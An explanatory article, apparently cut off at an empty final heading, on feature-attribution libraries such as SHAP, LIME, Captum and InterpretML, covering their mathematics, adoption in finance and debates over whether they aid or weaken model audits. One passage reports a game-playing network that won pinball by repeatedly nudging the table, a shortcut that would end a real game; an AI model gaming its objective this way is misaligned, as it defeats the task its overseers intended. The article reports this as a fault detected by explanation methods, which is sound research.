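# How easy-to-use explanation libraries affect practitioners' trust and the auditing of models

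## What explanation libraries compute

An explanation library is a software package that explains a machine-learning model's output with little code, usually as a chart. Most of these packages compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. For example, a lender whose model consists of a thousand decision trees cannot read the trees and work out why one applicant scored badly. A library can give the lender a short list showing how much low income lowered the score and how much length of employment raised it. Free packages include SHAP and LIME, which are among the best known and work on almost any model; Captum, from Facebook's AI group, which explains neural networks written in the PyTorch framework; and Microsoft's InterpretML, which also provides models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

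Data scientists use the charts to debug models and to decide whether to release them. Others use the charts to check a single decision or look for discrimination. Some researchers worry that because the charts take so little effort, people may trust them more than they should, and that the faults found in a model may depend on which tool happened to be available.

### From code to chart

SHAP's *Front page example (XGBoost)* starts with a table of Californian house prices and trains a model on it with XGBoost, a popular package for building large collections of decision trees. Two more lines produce the explanations. The first wraps the model with `shap.Explainer(model)`, and the second applies the resulting object to the data. Each chart then takes one line. The user never chooses a method or any settings, and the defaults determine several of these choices.

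The first output is usually a ranking of features. The plain version has one bar per feature, whose length is the average size of that feature's scores over all cases, ignoring sign. The "beeswarm" version replaces the bar with one dot per case, which also shows the direction and spread of the scores. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show why the spread matters. They trained a model to predict deaths over twenty years from 79 measurements on 14,407 people in a US health survey. Many medical tests, including some with little importance on average, had long right-hand tails of dots, because out-of-range readings are rare but sharply raise the model's estimate of risk for the people who have them.

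A dependence plot shows one feature's value on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis, again with one dot per case. In the mortality model, the dots for the many people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 mmHg sit at different heights because high pressure raises the predicted risk more at younger ages. Such vertical scatter is a sign that two features interact, but viewers have to know to look for it.

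SHAP draws a waterfall chart to explain a single prediction. The chart starts at the model's average output and adds one bar per feature, red for an increase and blue for a decrease, until the total reaches the output for that case. According to SHAP's documentation, the default bars for an XGBoost classifier add up to log-odds, which must be converted to get a probability. A bar of length 1 raises the predicted probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

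### The SHAP value

The numbers behind all these charts are SHAP values. They come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 answer to a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally and may have helped one another. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. Others had done so before; Lundberg and Lee added a common framework, faster ways to estimate the values, and the SHAP package itself. For a feature $i$ the formula is

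$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, $F$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is any set of $|S|$ features that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in expected output when a feature is added, taken over all possible orders.

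For example, a model might score loan applicants from 0 to 1 using two features, income and age. For one applicant, its expected output is 0.20 with neither feature, 0.50 with income alone, 0.30 with age alone, and 0.80 with both. The features can be added in only two orders, income first or age first.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then age | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
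| Age, then income | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Income gets a score of 0.40 and age 0.20. These add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.80, and a waterfall chart would show them as two red bars. On its own, income adds 0.30 and age adds 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both features, and the formula splits it evenly between them. A reader cannot recover this joint part from the two final scores. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values show it in a grid with a separate entry for every pair of features, but the ranking and the waterfall chart do not include these values.

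The case for dividing credit this way rests on a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties a set of scores should have. The scores must sum to the output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, its score must not fall (consistency). Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

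The theorem does not specify $v(S)$. Few models accept a row with missing values, so the library usually fills them in from background data, a set of reference cases. The scores depend on which cases it uses and on how it treats correlated features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey SHAP and its many relatives in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of such assumptions.

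### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The loan example needed four values of $v$, one for each set of features the model might have. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, because it can be added to or left out of every existing set, so $d$ features require $2^d$ values. Thirty features require more than a billion. Explaining one person's prediction from the 79 measurements in the mortality study would require about 6 × 10²³ values, each an average over many background cases.

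KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of the sets. It works with any model, since it only has to feed in inputs and collect outputs. For each sampled set it finds $v(S)$. It then fits a linear regression with one coefficient per feature, so that the coefficients of the features in $S$ add up as nearly as possible to the gap between $v(S)$ and the output with no features. The trick lies in how much each set counts:

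$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that when the regression uses these weights and includes every set, its coefficients are the Shapley values. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of 0.0014, seventy times less. Small sets show the effect of a feature nearly alone, and large sets show the effect of removing it. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to sum to the right total. In the loan example, the regression must find two coefficients that sum to 0.60 and are as close as possible to 0.30 for income and 0.10 for age. Adding 0.10 to each gives 0.40 and 0.20, as before.

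Because KernelSHAP relies on sampling, a second run can give slightly different bars. It is also slow. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that low-noise estimates from methods of this general kind would take almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data, which has 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, and that interaction values would take more than three years.

TreeSHAP gains speed by working only on decision trees and sums of trees, which are the most popular non-linear models in practice. A tree sends each case through a series of splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. When $S$ lacks the feature that a split needs, the algorithm goes down both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. A tree has few leaves, so vast numbers of sets end up at the same ones. Instead of handling each set separately, which would take far too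 long, TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks, for every size of set, what proportion of all the sets reaches each leaf. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the running time then grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in any tree and $D$ the depth. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each and a depth of four take about 256,000 basic steps, however many features there are. Later algorithms are faster. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reconstructs one by Yu and colleagues whose running time per tree grows only with $LD$, though it is more prone to numerical error than the version they went on to publish.

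TreeSHAP's results contain no sampling noise, and SHAP's documentation describes the method as exact, but it is exact only under a given rule for filling in absent features. If the user supplies background data, the library switches to a different rule by default, so the same model and case can produce different feature attributions with and without that data.

### LIME, saliency maps, attention weights and glassbox models

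Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the year before SHAP appeared. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input. To explain one prediction, it makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for text by deleting words at random and for images by graying out patches. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a small linear model to the results, with a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. In one example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME traced its predictions to words like "Posting" and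 "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge limits. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model may fit, and graying out patches cannot explain a model that relies on a sepia tint over the whole picture. KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression but replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with Shapley weights.

For image models, the usual display is a saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed theirs from derivatives. An image network gives each class, such as "dog", a score. The derivative of that score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, computes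 the derivatives for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values, kept the largest among the color channels for each pixel and drew the result as an image. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score a lot, up or down, but the map does not show whether that pixel raised the score. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, put this method and many related ones behind one interface, so a user can switch methods with hardly any change to the code. Several of the related methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image, and the user has to choose that baseline.

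Packages such as BertViz visualize a language model's attention weights as lines between words, heavier for larger weights. Nearly all language models are transformers, which handle text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions by taking a weighted average of what they hold. To compute these attention weights, the network multiplies a "query" vector from the gathering position with a "key" vector from each position it could draw on, then turns the products into positive numbers that sum to one. Drawing the weights needs no extra method because the model already computes them, and that must be a large part of the attraction. But a big model has dozens of layers, each with many parallel sets of weights called heads, so somebody has to decide which to draw or how to average them.

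SHAP, LIME and gradient-based saliency maps are post-hoc explanations: a separate method computes them for a finished model. A glassbox model does without that step, since its form is simple enough for its own parts to serve as the explanation. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, built one that they named the Explainable Boosting Machine. It is a generalized additive model, which has the form

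$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

The expected outcome $E[y]$, after a fixed rescaling $g$, equals a constant $\beta_0$ plus one term $f_j(x_j)$ for each feature $x_j$. Each $f_j$ is a flexible curve fitted to the data. Because it depends on a single feature, the user can plot it and see that feature's whole effect. The training procedure cycles through the features in very small steps so that their order does not matter. The model makes a prediction by looking up one contribution per feature and adding them, and InterpretML's chart for one person displays those same contributions. Optional terms for pairs of features allow the model to include interactions. The loan example depends on such an interaction, because without one income adds the same amount (on the scale of $g$) whether or not age has already been included.

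The simple form lost little accuracy in Nori and colleagues' tests. They measured the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On US census data about income, their model scored 0.928, level with LightGBM, another tree package, and slightly above XGBoost at 0.922. On credit fraud data, XGBoost scored higher, 0.981 to 0.975. The tests used tables with at most 30 columns, though, and the approach works poorly on images and text because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

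The two kinds of explanation look much alike on screen. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists either InterpretML or SHAP to examine a model of the same census data. Both packages provided an overall ranking of the features, a plot for each feature and a chart explaining the prediction for one person. A hurried user could easily miss that the bars in InterpretML's charts are parts of the model itself, while SHAP's are calculated from the model.

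### Trust and audits

Research on explanations uses "trust" in several senses, and the evidence is hard to interpret unless readers separate them. People may say that they trust a model or a chart, for instance by choosing "strong" on a confidence scale. They may also rely on it, by accepting its recommendation or putting the model into service. Whether that reliance is deserved depends on how accurate the model is. Over-trust means relying on a tool or model more than its accuracy warrants, and people can do this even while saying they have doubts.

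Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and two reviewers each follow it 80 times and overrule it 20 times. One overrules exactly the 20 mistakes and makes 100 correct decisions. The other overrules 20 correct answers, follows every mistake and makes 60 correct decisions. Both relied on the model equally often and might well report equal confidence, so a study that measures only how people feel, or only how often they agree with the model, cannot tell them apart. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, therefore used separate measures when fraud analysts and other participants reviewed cases. The researchers logged each decision, whether it was correct and how long it took, and separately asked reviewers how confident they were and how clear the explanation seemed. They treat a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy as the mark of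 automation bias.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after release. A user can also trust the explanation tool, with or without trusting the model. The newsgroup classifier, for example, deserved distrust, but a user had to believe LIME to see that.

An audit is a structured examination of a model for faults. The auditor decides which faults to look for, such as higher error rates for one group of applicants or dependence on a column that will not be available in real use, then runs tests and records the results for whoever decides what to do with the model. The auditor often works for the model's maker, either as the data scientist who built the model or as part of a separate validation team. Outsiders such as regulators, academics, and consultants hired by the maker also audit models, as do journalists,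 who may not have permission.

A user's access to the model limits which of these tools they can use. KernelSHAP and LIME are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, although a company's public website may not allow 5,000 queries for a single explanation. TreeSHAP requires the trees themselves, a saliency map requires gradients, and an attention display requires the network's internal attention weights. An outsider without a copy of the model can't use any of the last three. Auditors call tools white-box if they read or change a network's internal activations.

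Researchers often plant a fault to test whether a tool would catch it. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on a year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, and ran it on the following three years. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error. They then used TreeSHAP to divide the error, instead of the prediction, among the features, and the plot for room 6 clearly showed when the swap began. A similar plot revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records that affected the feature for general anesthesia. This is good evidence that attributions can reveal faults that are not visible in the overall error. But the researchers knew where to look for the swapped rooms, and an auditor who did not would have had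 to check 2,185 features.

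## How widely the libraries are used and why people choose them

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 64% of firms using AI computed Shapley values for at least some of it. Only feature importance, a general ranking of the features, was more common, at 72%. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, and more than half of the firms used three or more methods. The 118 firms that answered included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the 118 already used AI.

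These percentages are shares of firms, not models. The large UK banks had a median of 39 AI applications, and a bank that ran SHAP on only one application would count the same as a bank that ran it on all 39.

In the same survey, 34% of firms using AI or planning to use it reported complete understanding of it, and 46% reported only partial understanding. About 46 firms were in the second group. At most 12 of them were still at the planning stage, and only about 17 of the firms already using AI had no explanation method, so at least about 17 firms had a method and still understood their AI only in part. The Bank attributes the lack of understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all applications. Explanation libraries help less with these models. KernelSHAP can show which inputs moved a bought model's output, but not what data the supplier trained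 it on.

The Bank planned a fourth edition of the survey for 2026, according to a letter published by RegAlert.

### Downloads, stars and code

Outside finance, the usual evidence of adoption is the number of downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python programmers install software. SHAP has 3.3 million downloads a week, according to DepScope's *shap*, a page of package statistics. LIME has about a thirtieth as many, according to DepScope's *lime*, and Captum, the package by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, has slightly fewer than LIME. The InterpretML figure, from Cloudsmith's *interpret-core*, is older and covers only the core of the package.

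| Package | Downloads in a week | Latest release at the time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3,339,497 | March 2026 |
| LIME | 112,705 | June 2020 |
| Captum | 108,350 | March 2025 |
| InterpretML (core) | 84,618 | 2024 |

SHAP's downloads are also growing fast. Its weekly figure works out at about 14 million a month, nearly twice the 7.5 million that ClickHouse's *shap* reported for a month in spring 2025. LIME still gets more than 100,000 downloads a week, although nobody has updated it since 2020. People may still choose it because they know the name, or old projects may keep reinstalling it.

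Reinstallation is a serious problem with all these numbers. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* warns that download counts may include automated builds and mirrors. Many companies have servers that rebuild and test software whenever a programmer changes it, and each rebuild can download SHAP again even if nobody looks at its output. Mirrors are copies of all of PyPI. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer. This should exclude most mirrors, but automated builds generally use pip too. Download counts can also understate use, because an analyst may use one installation for years.

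Counting the projects that require a package avoids some of the problems with counting downloads. In *Package Usage*, a French government software index on code.gouv.fr, 298 other packages depend on SHAP, 64 on LIME and 51 on Captum. SHAP leads LIME by less than five to one on this measure, but by eighteen to one on monthly downloads in the same index. Automated reinstallation may account for part of the difference. The index also lists code repositories that use each package: eight for SHAP, four for LIME and two for Captum. One of SHAP's eight belongs to the Pass Culture, a state scheme that gives young people money to spend on culture. This is firmer evidence of use than a download, because a programmer deliberately added SHAP to the project, but it doesn't show that anyone acted on the output.

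Researchers sometimes measure a library's popularity by its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) compared ten explanation methods this way and found that SHAP and LIME had the most stars. By spring 2026 SHAP had 25,354, according to DepScope. Ecosyste.ms recorded 6,664 for InterpretML in September 2025 and lists 5,388 for Captum. People can star a package with one click, even if they have never run it.

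Scientific use is even harder to count. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects* lists just 13 papers that mention the SHAP package, most of them biomedical, on subjects such as recovery after cardiac arrest and the return of throat cancer after treatment. All 13 date from 2019 to 2021, and the same page shows more than seven million SHAP downloads a month, so the list must miss nearly all scientific use.

### Speed, defaults and popularity

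Part of SHAP's appeal is that it works with the models people already have. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses to build its trees, accounted for 32% of AI applications in the Bank of England survey, followed by transformers with 10%. SHAP's project description, reproduced on a package leaderboard under the title *shap*, advertises a high-speed exact algorithm for XGBoost and four other tree packages. The same two lines of code work for all five. A bank with a boosted-tree credit model can therefore get SHAP charts without changing the model or learning a new tool.

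Speed comparisons between SHAP and LIME depend heavily on which SHAP algorithm the user runs. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* rates LIME as much faster, especially on tree-based models. That is believable for KernelSHAP but hard to reconcile with TreeSHAP. For a model of a thousand small trees, TreeSHAP takes about 256,000 steps, while LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input has to pass through some 20 million splits. That is about eighty times as many, though the two kinds of step aren't identical. Someone who reads that SHAP is slow and then gets an instant answer from the default may not realize that the library has chosen a different algorithm.

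SHAP's charts have defaults too. A dependence plot can use color to show how a second feature changes the effect of the first, and SHAP picks the second feature automatically. In the library's housing example, which plots latitude, it selects longitude for the color. That choice is sensible, and the user doesn't have to think about which features might interact. But a user looking for a particular interaction, such as between income and age in a loan model, may get a plot of a different one unless they override the default.

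Practitioners who compare explanation methods care about stability. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Many had experimented with LIME and SHAP to get a sense of how a model reached a particular decision, but were generally uneasy about both. A principal data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the features included. The same person said SHAP gave consistent results, but added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." This caution was justified, because TreeSHAP would be just as consistent with badly chosen background data.

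Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals and looked for people who had already dealt with interpretability problems, so the typical user of a SHAP chart may well be less wary. But experience doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical trouble with explanation methods: they struggled to frame the problem, had to rely on other people to investigate it, and lacked standard practices across teams. After trying early designs for a learning aid with seven practitioners, the researchers described self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular teaching while they work. If even these people never quite master the methods, they will keep relying on a library's defaults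 for many decisions.

Teams may adopt an explanation method because it is popular, even if it works badly in their product. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a team that added SHAP and LIME to a web application that predicted whether a set of Python files implemented machine learning. The two methods highlighted the words that counted for or against each prediction. The researchers note that both are "widely marketed" as ways to explain black-box models, yet the application's users struggled to understand the highlighting. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), another interview study, reports low satisfaction with explanation methods for language systems. High download figures are therefore poor evidence that users find the output helpful. Popularity may still reassure people, and some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study trusted SHAP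 partly because it was popular.

Users sometimes get SHAP because the maker of another tool chose it. DepScope's *aiverify-shap-toolbox* lists a component that adds SHAP to AI Verify, a toolkit from Singapore for testing AI systems. An organization that adopts the toolkit already has a reason to explain its models with SHAP rather than another method.

### Compliance and persuasion

Regulators create much of the demand for explanations, though they don't necessarily ask for a particular method. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people in about thirty organizations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and those in finance said every model had to pass an internal audit before release. The audits followed guidance such as SR 11-7, a US document on managing model risk, which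 called for a check of the model's conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and a comparison of predictions with outcomes. A bank can do all of this without SHAP, but the data scientists saw explanations as a way to check soundness on individual cases.

British regulators have taken a similarly broad approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, discussed explainability with chief risk officers as one part of managing model risk, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). At separate roundtables, banks and insurers saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. When rules are this general, a firm has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate explanation, which gives an advantage to a free library that produces a chart in seconds.

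A very large proportion of Hong and colleagues' interviewees named compliance as a main reason they needed interpretability. Persuading colleagues mattered too, and often came before the data scientists' own understanding of the model. The finance data scientist who had found LIME volatile described giving plots to internal audit and the teams responsible for legal compliance and fair lending, so that those teams could explain the work to their superiors. As the teams came to trust the work, the data scientists gained more freedom to choose types of model and faced less demanding monitoring. This is reasonable if the plots are accurate and the auditors know how to read them, but otherwise the model gets less scrutiny than it needs.

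People sometimes seem to value an explanation mainly because it is there. A few people told Hong and colleagues that including one signaled "due diligence" and reassured others, whether or not it could account for a particular decision. A research scientist in Bhatt and colleagues' study said senior managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and in some organizations it became a checkbox.

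The people who build a model are the ones who most often read the libraries' output. Bhatt and colleagues' second group, about thirty people from some twenty organizations, reported using explanations mostly to help engineers debug and check models before release. Shapley values were the most common form of feature importance. Of the eight deployments the researchers summarize, six used feature importance. Five of the eight were for machine-learning engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of the interviewees had deployed a method for explaining a model as a whole. Organizations hesitated to show explanations to people affected by the decisions because the charts often conflicted with expert understanding, could take too long to compute and might leak private data. The group came mostly from members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit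 that develops guidance on AI practice, so it probably overrepresents organizations with an interest in the subject.

How these organizations judged explanations is more worrying than who read them. In three of the eight deployments, the criterion was completeness, meaning that the scores add up correctly. SHAP values always do, even when the background data is unsuitable, so passing this test is little evidence that the chart is useful. Many organizations also tried to match explanations to experts' intuition as closely as possible. This can catch a nonsensical chart, but a correct explanation of a faulty model should look wrong to an expert. Engineers did use such disagreements to find problems, but they first had to work out whether the model, the chart or the expert was wrong.

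## The main views of what these tools do to scrutiny

Researchers disagree about whether explanation libraries lead people to examine models more closely or less. Supporters argue that people will run a check if it takes only minutes, and that it can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Others think the charts these libraries produce are useful but that most people misread them, so both the tools and how people use them need to change. The harshest critics would keep post-hoc explanations out of high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment.

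### A check that takes minutes

The case for easy tools starts with a weakness in how data scientists usually check models. They mostly judge a model by its accuracy on data held back from training, but that data usually comes from the same source as the training data and has the same flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that this check can lead people to choose the worse model. Their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words like "Posting", got 94% of held-back posts right, while a version trained without many of those words got 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity, the original got 57.3% right and the cleaned-up version got 69.0%.

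Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who had no training in machine learning. Most of those who saw explanations from the two classifiers side by side could tell which would do better on new material. In another test, participants read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. The researchers retrained it and repeated the process with other participants for two more rounds. The final classifier did much better on the web pages, which none of the participants had seen. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working in turn needed less than 11 minutes in total.

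Their best-known experiment used photographs of huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction.

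Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The increase in mentions of snow is hard to explain without LIME. The drop in trust is weaker evidence, since no group answered twice without explanations, and being asked the same question again may make people suspicious. The students also didn't see explanations of a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME helps people tell good models from bad ones or just makes them warier. It also doesn't test the claim about ease, because the researchers gave the students the explanations instead of waiting to see who would ask for them.

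Supporters can also point to faults that nobody planted. Researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" if it gets right answers from the wrong cues, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. On a horse picture, the heatmap for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, while the heatmap for the other, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's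 source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the heatmap by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". They found something similar in a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers, and recordings of the games showed that it scored by repeatedly nudging the table, which would end the game on a real machine.

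But the same study also shows the limits of reading heatmaps one at a time, which the researchers call laborious and costly. They therefore wrote a program that sorts the heatmaps for a whole dataset into groups. With it, they found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object. The network was recognizing airplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the software added to make pictures square. An explanation library normally gives its user single charts, so someone with a standard tool might well have missed the padding too.

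SHAP's supporters also have a mathematical argument. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) points out that existing importance scores for tree models were inconsistent. A lender that retrained its model to depend less on postal code might see the score for postal code fall even though the model now depended on it more. SHAP values rule this out, as long as the lender fills in absent features the same way both times.

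The uniqueness theorem needs a symmetry condition that Lundberg and Lee left out because they thought it was redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a form of it. Symmetry means that two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set of other features. In the earlier loan example, a method that always added income before age would score both at 0.30. That method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but its scores differ from the SHAP values of 0.40 and 0.20. Few people would object to symmetry, so the case for SHAP still holds. But the theorem is about dividing credit fairly, and it doesn't guarantee that readers will draw the right conclusion from the chart.

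### Useful charts that people misread

Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted both SHAP and InterpretML's glassbox charts. They attribute this partly to the mere existence of the charts and partly to the tools being publicly available. They therefore see easy access, which supporters consider the main benefit, as part of the problem. They don't want people to give up the tools, because the charts sometimes helped participants find real problems in the data.

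Kaur and colleagues argue that the charts encourage quick judgments but take slow, careful reading to understand. One participant complained that "every detail about them requires that I think slow." They would like tools to answer follow-up questions, so that users can start with a hypothesis and pursue it, and to prompt users to reason before they decide. They also want developers to test the tools on users at every stage of development.

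Kaur, Adar and colleagues argue in *Sensible AI* (2022) that better charts alone will always fall short. A chart can show a doctor which symptoms led to a predicted diagnosis, but not that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating or that nurses have noticed related symptoms in the visiting family. They draw on work by Karl Weick, who studied how people in organizations make sense of surprising events and held that people tend to settle for a plausible account and stop looking for an accurate one. Their proposed remedies come from organizations that have to be unusually reliable. For example, each member of a care team might review the diagnosis alone before the team discusses it, and anyone who overrules the software might have to record why. This is a theoretical framework with illustrative cases, so how much it would improve decisions is still a guess.

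A newer proposal, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), puts more of the burden on whoever supplies the explanation. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and that saving more than $14,000 cannot hurt her chances. With a complicated model, both assumptions may be false, and she has no way to find out.

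Günther and colleagues want the bank to work out where its advice holds and print this on a card. In their example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is that an applicant raise their savings to 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, but a change of job could alter the result. This standard is demanding, because a bank may find that it has no reliable advice to put on the card. Günther and colleagues accept that risk. They cite earlier work showing that scores for a single prediction are informative only if the model is simple enough, and they want the cards to expose useless explanations.

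### The wrong instrument for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for replacing complicated models instead of explaining them. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't trust it in the other nine-tenths either.

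An explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so ProPublica's model could show an effect of race even if COMPAS never used it.

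This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model's predictions, as ProPublica's did. A SHAP value is an average, and leaving out detail doesn't make an average wrong. Some later papers overstate the case. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes post-hoc explanations as having no formal connection to the original model, yet TreeSHAP calculates its scores from the trees themselves. Rudin more carefully suggests calling such numbers summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations. Even an accurate summary can leave out what a user most needs. In Rudin's example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

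Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and fixing them. Rudin reports that a model with only three rules predicts arrests in Broward County, Florida, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

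Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, no organization should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker version of the rule, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This would at least make people try interpretable models, which *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says most never do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that people who claim to need a black box should prove it, but cautions that the accuracy of the interpretable model "must be tested, not assumed."

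Rudin makes one concession to the supporters of easy tools, writing that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed a flaw in a neural network that read X-rays. The network had picked up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition.

### The pneumonia model

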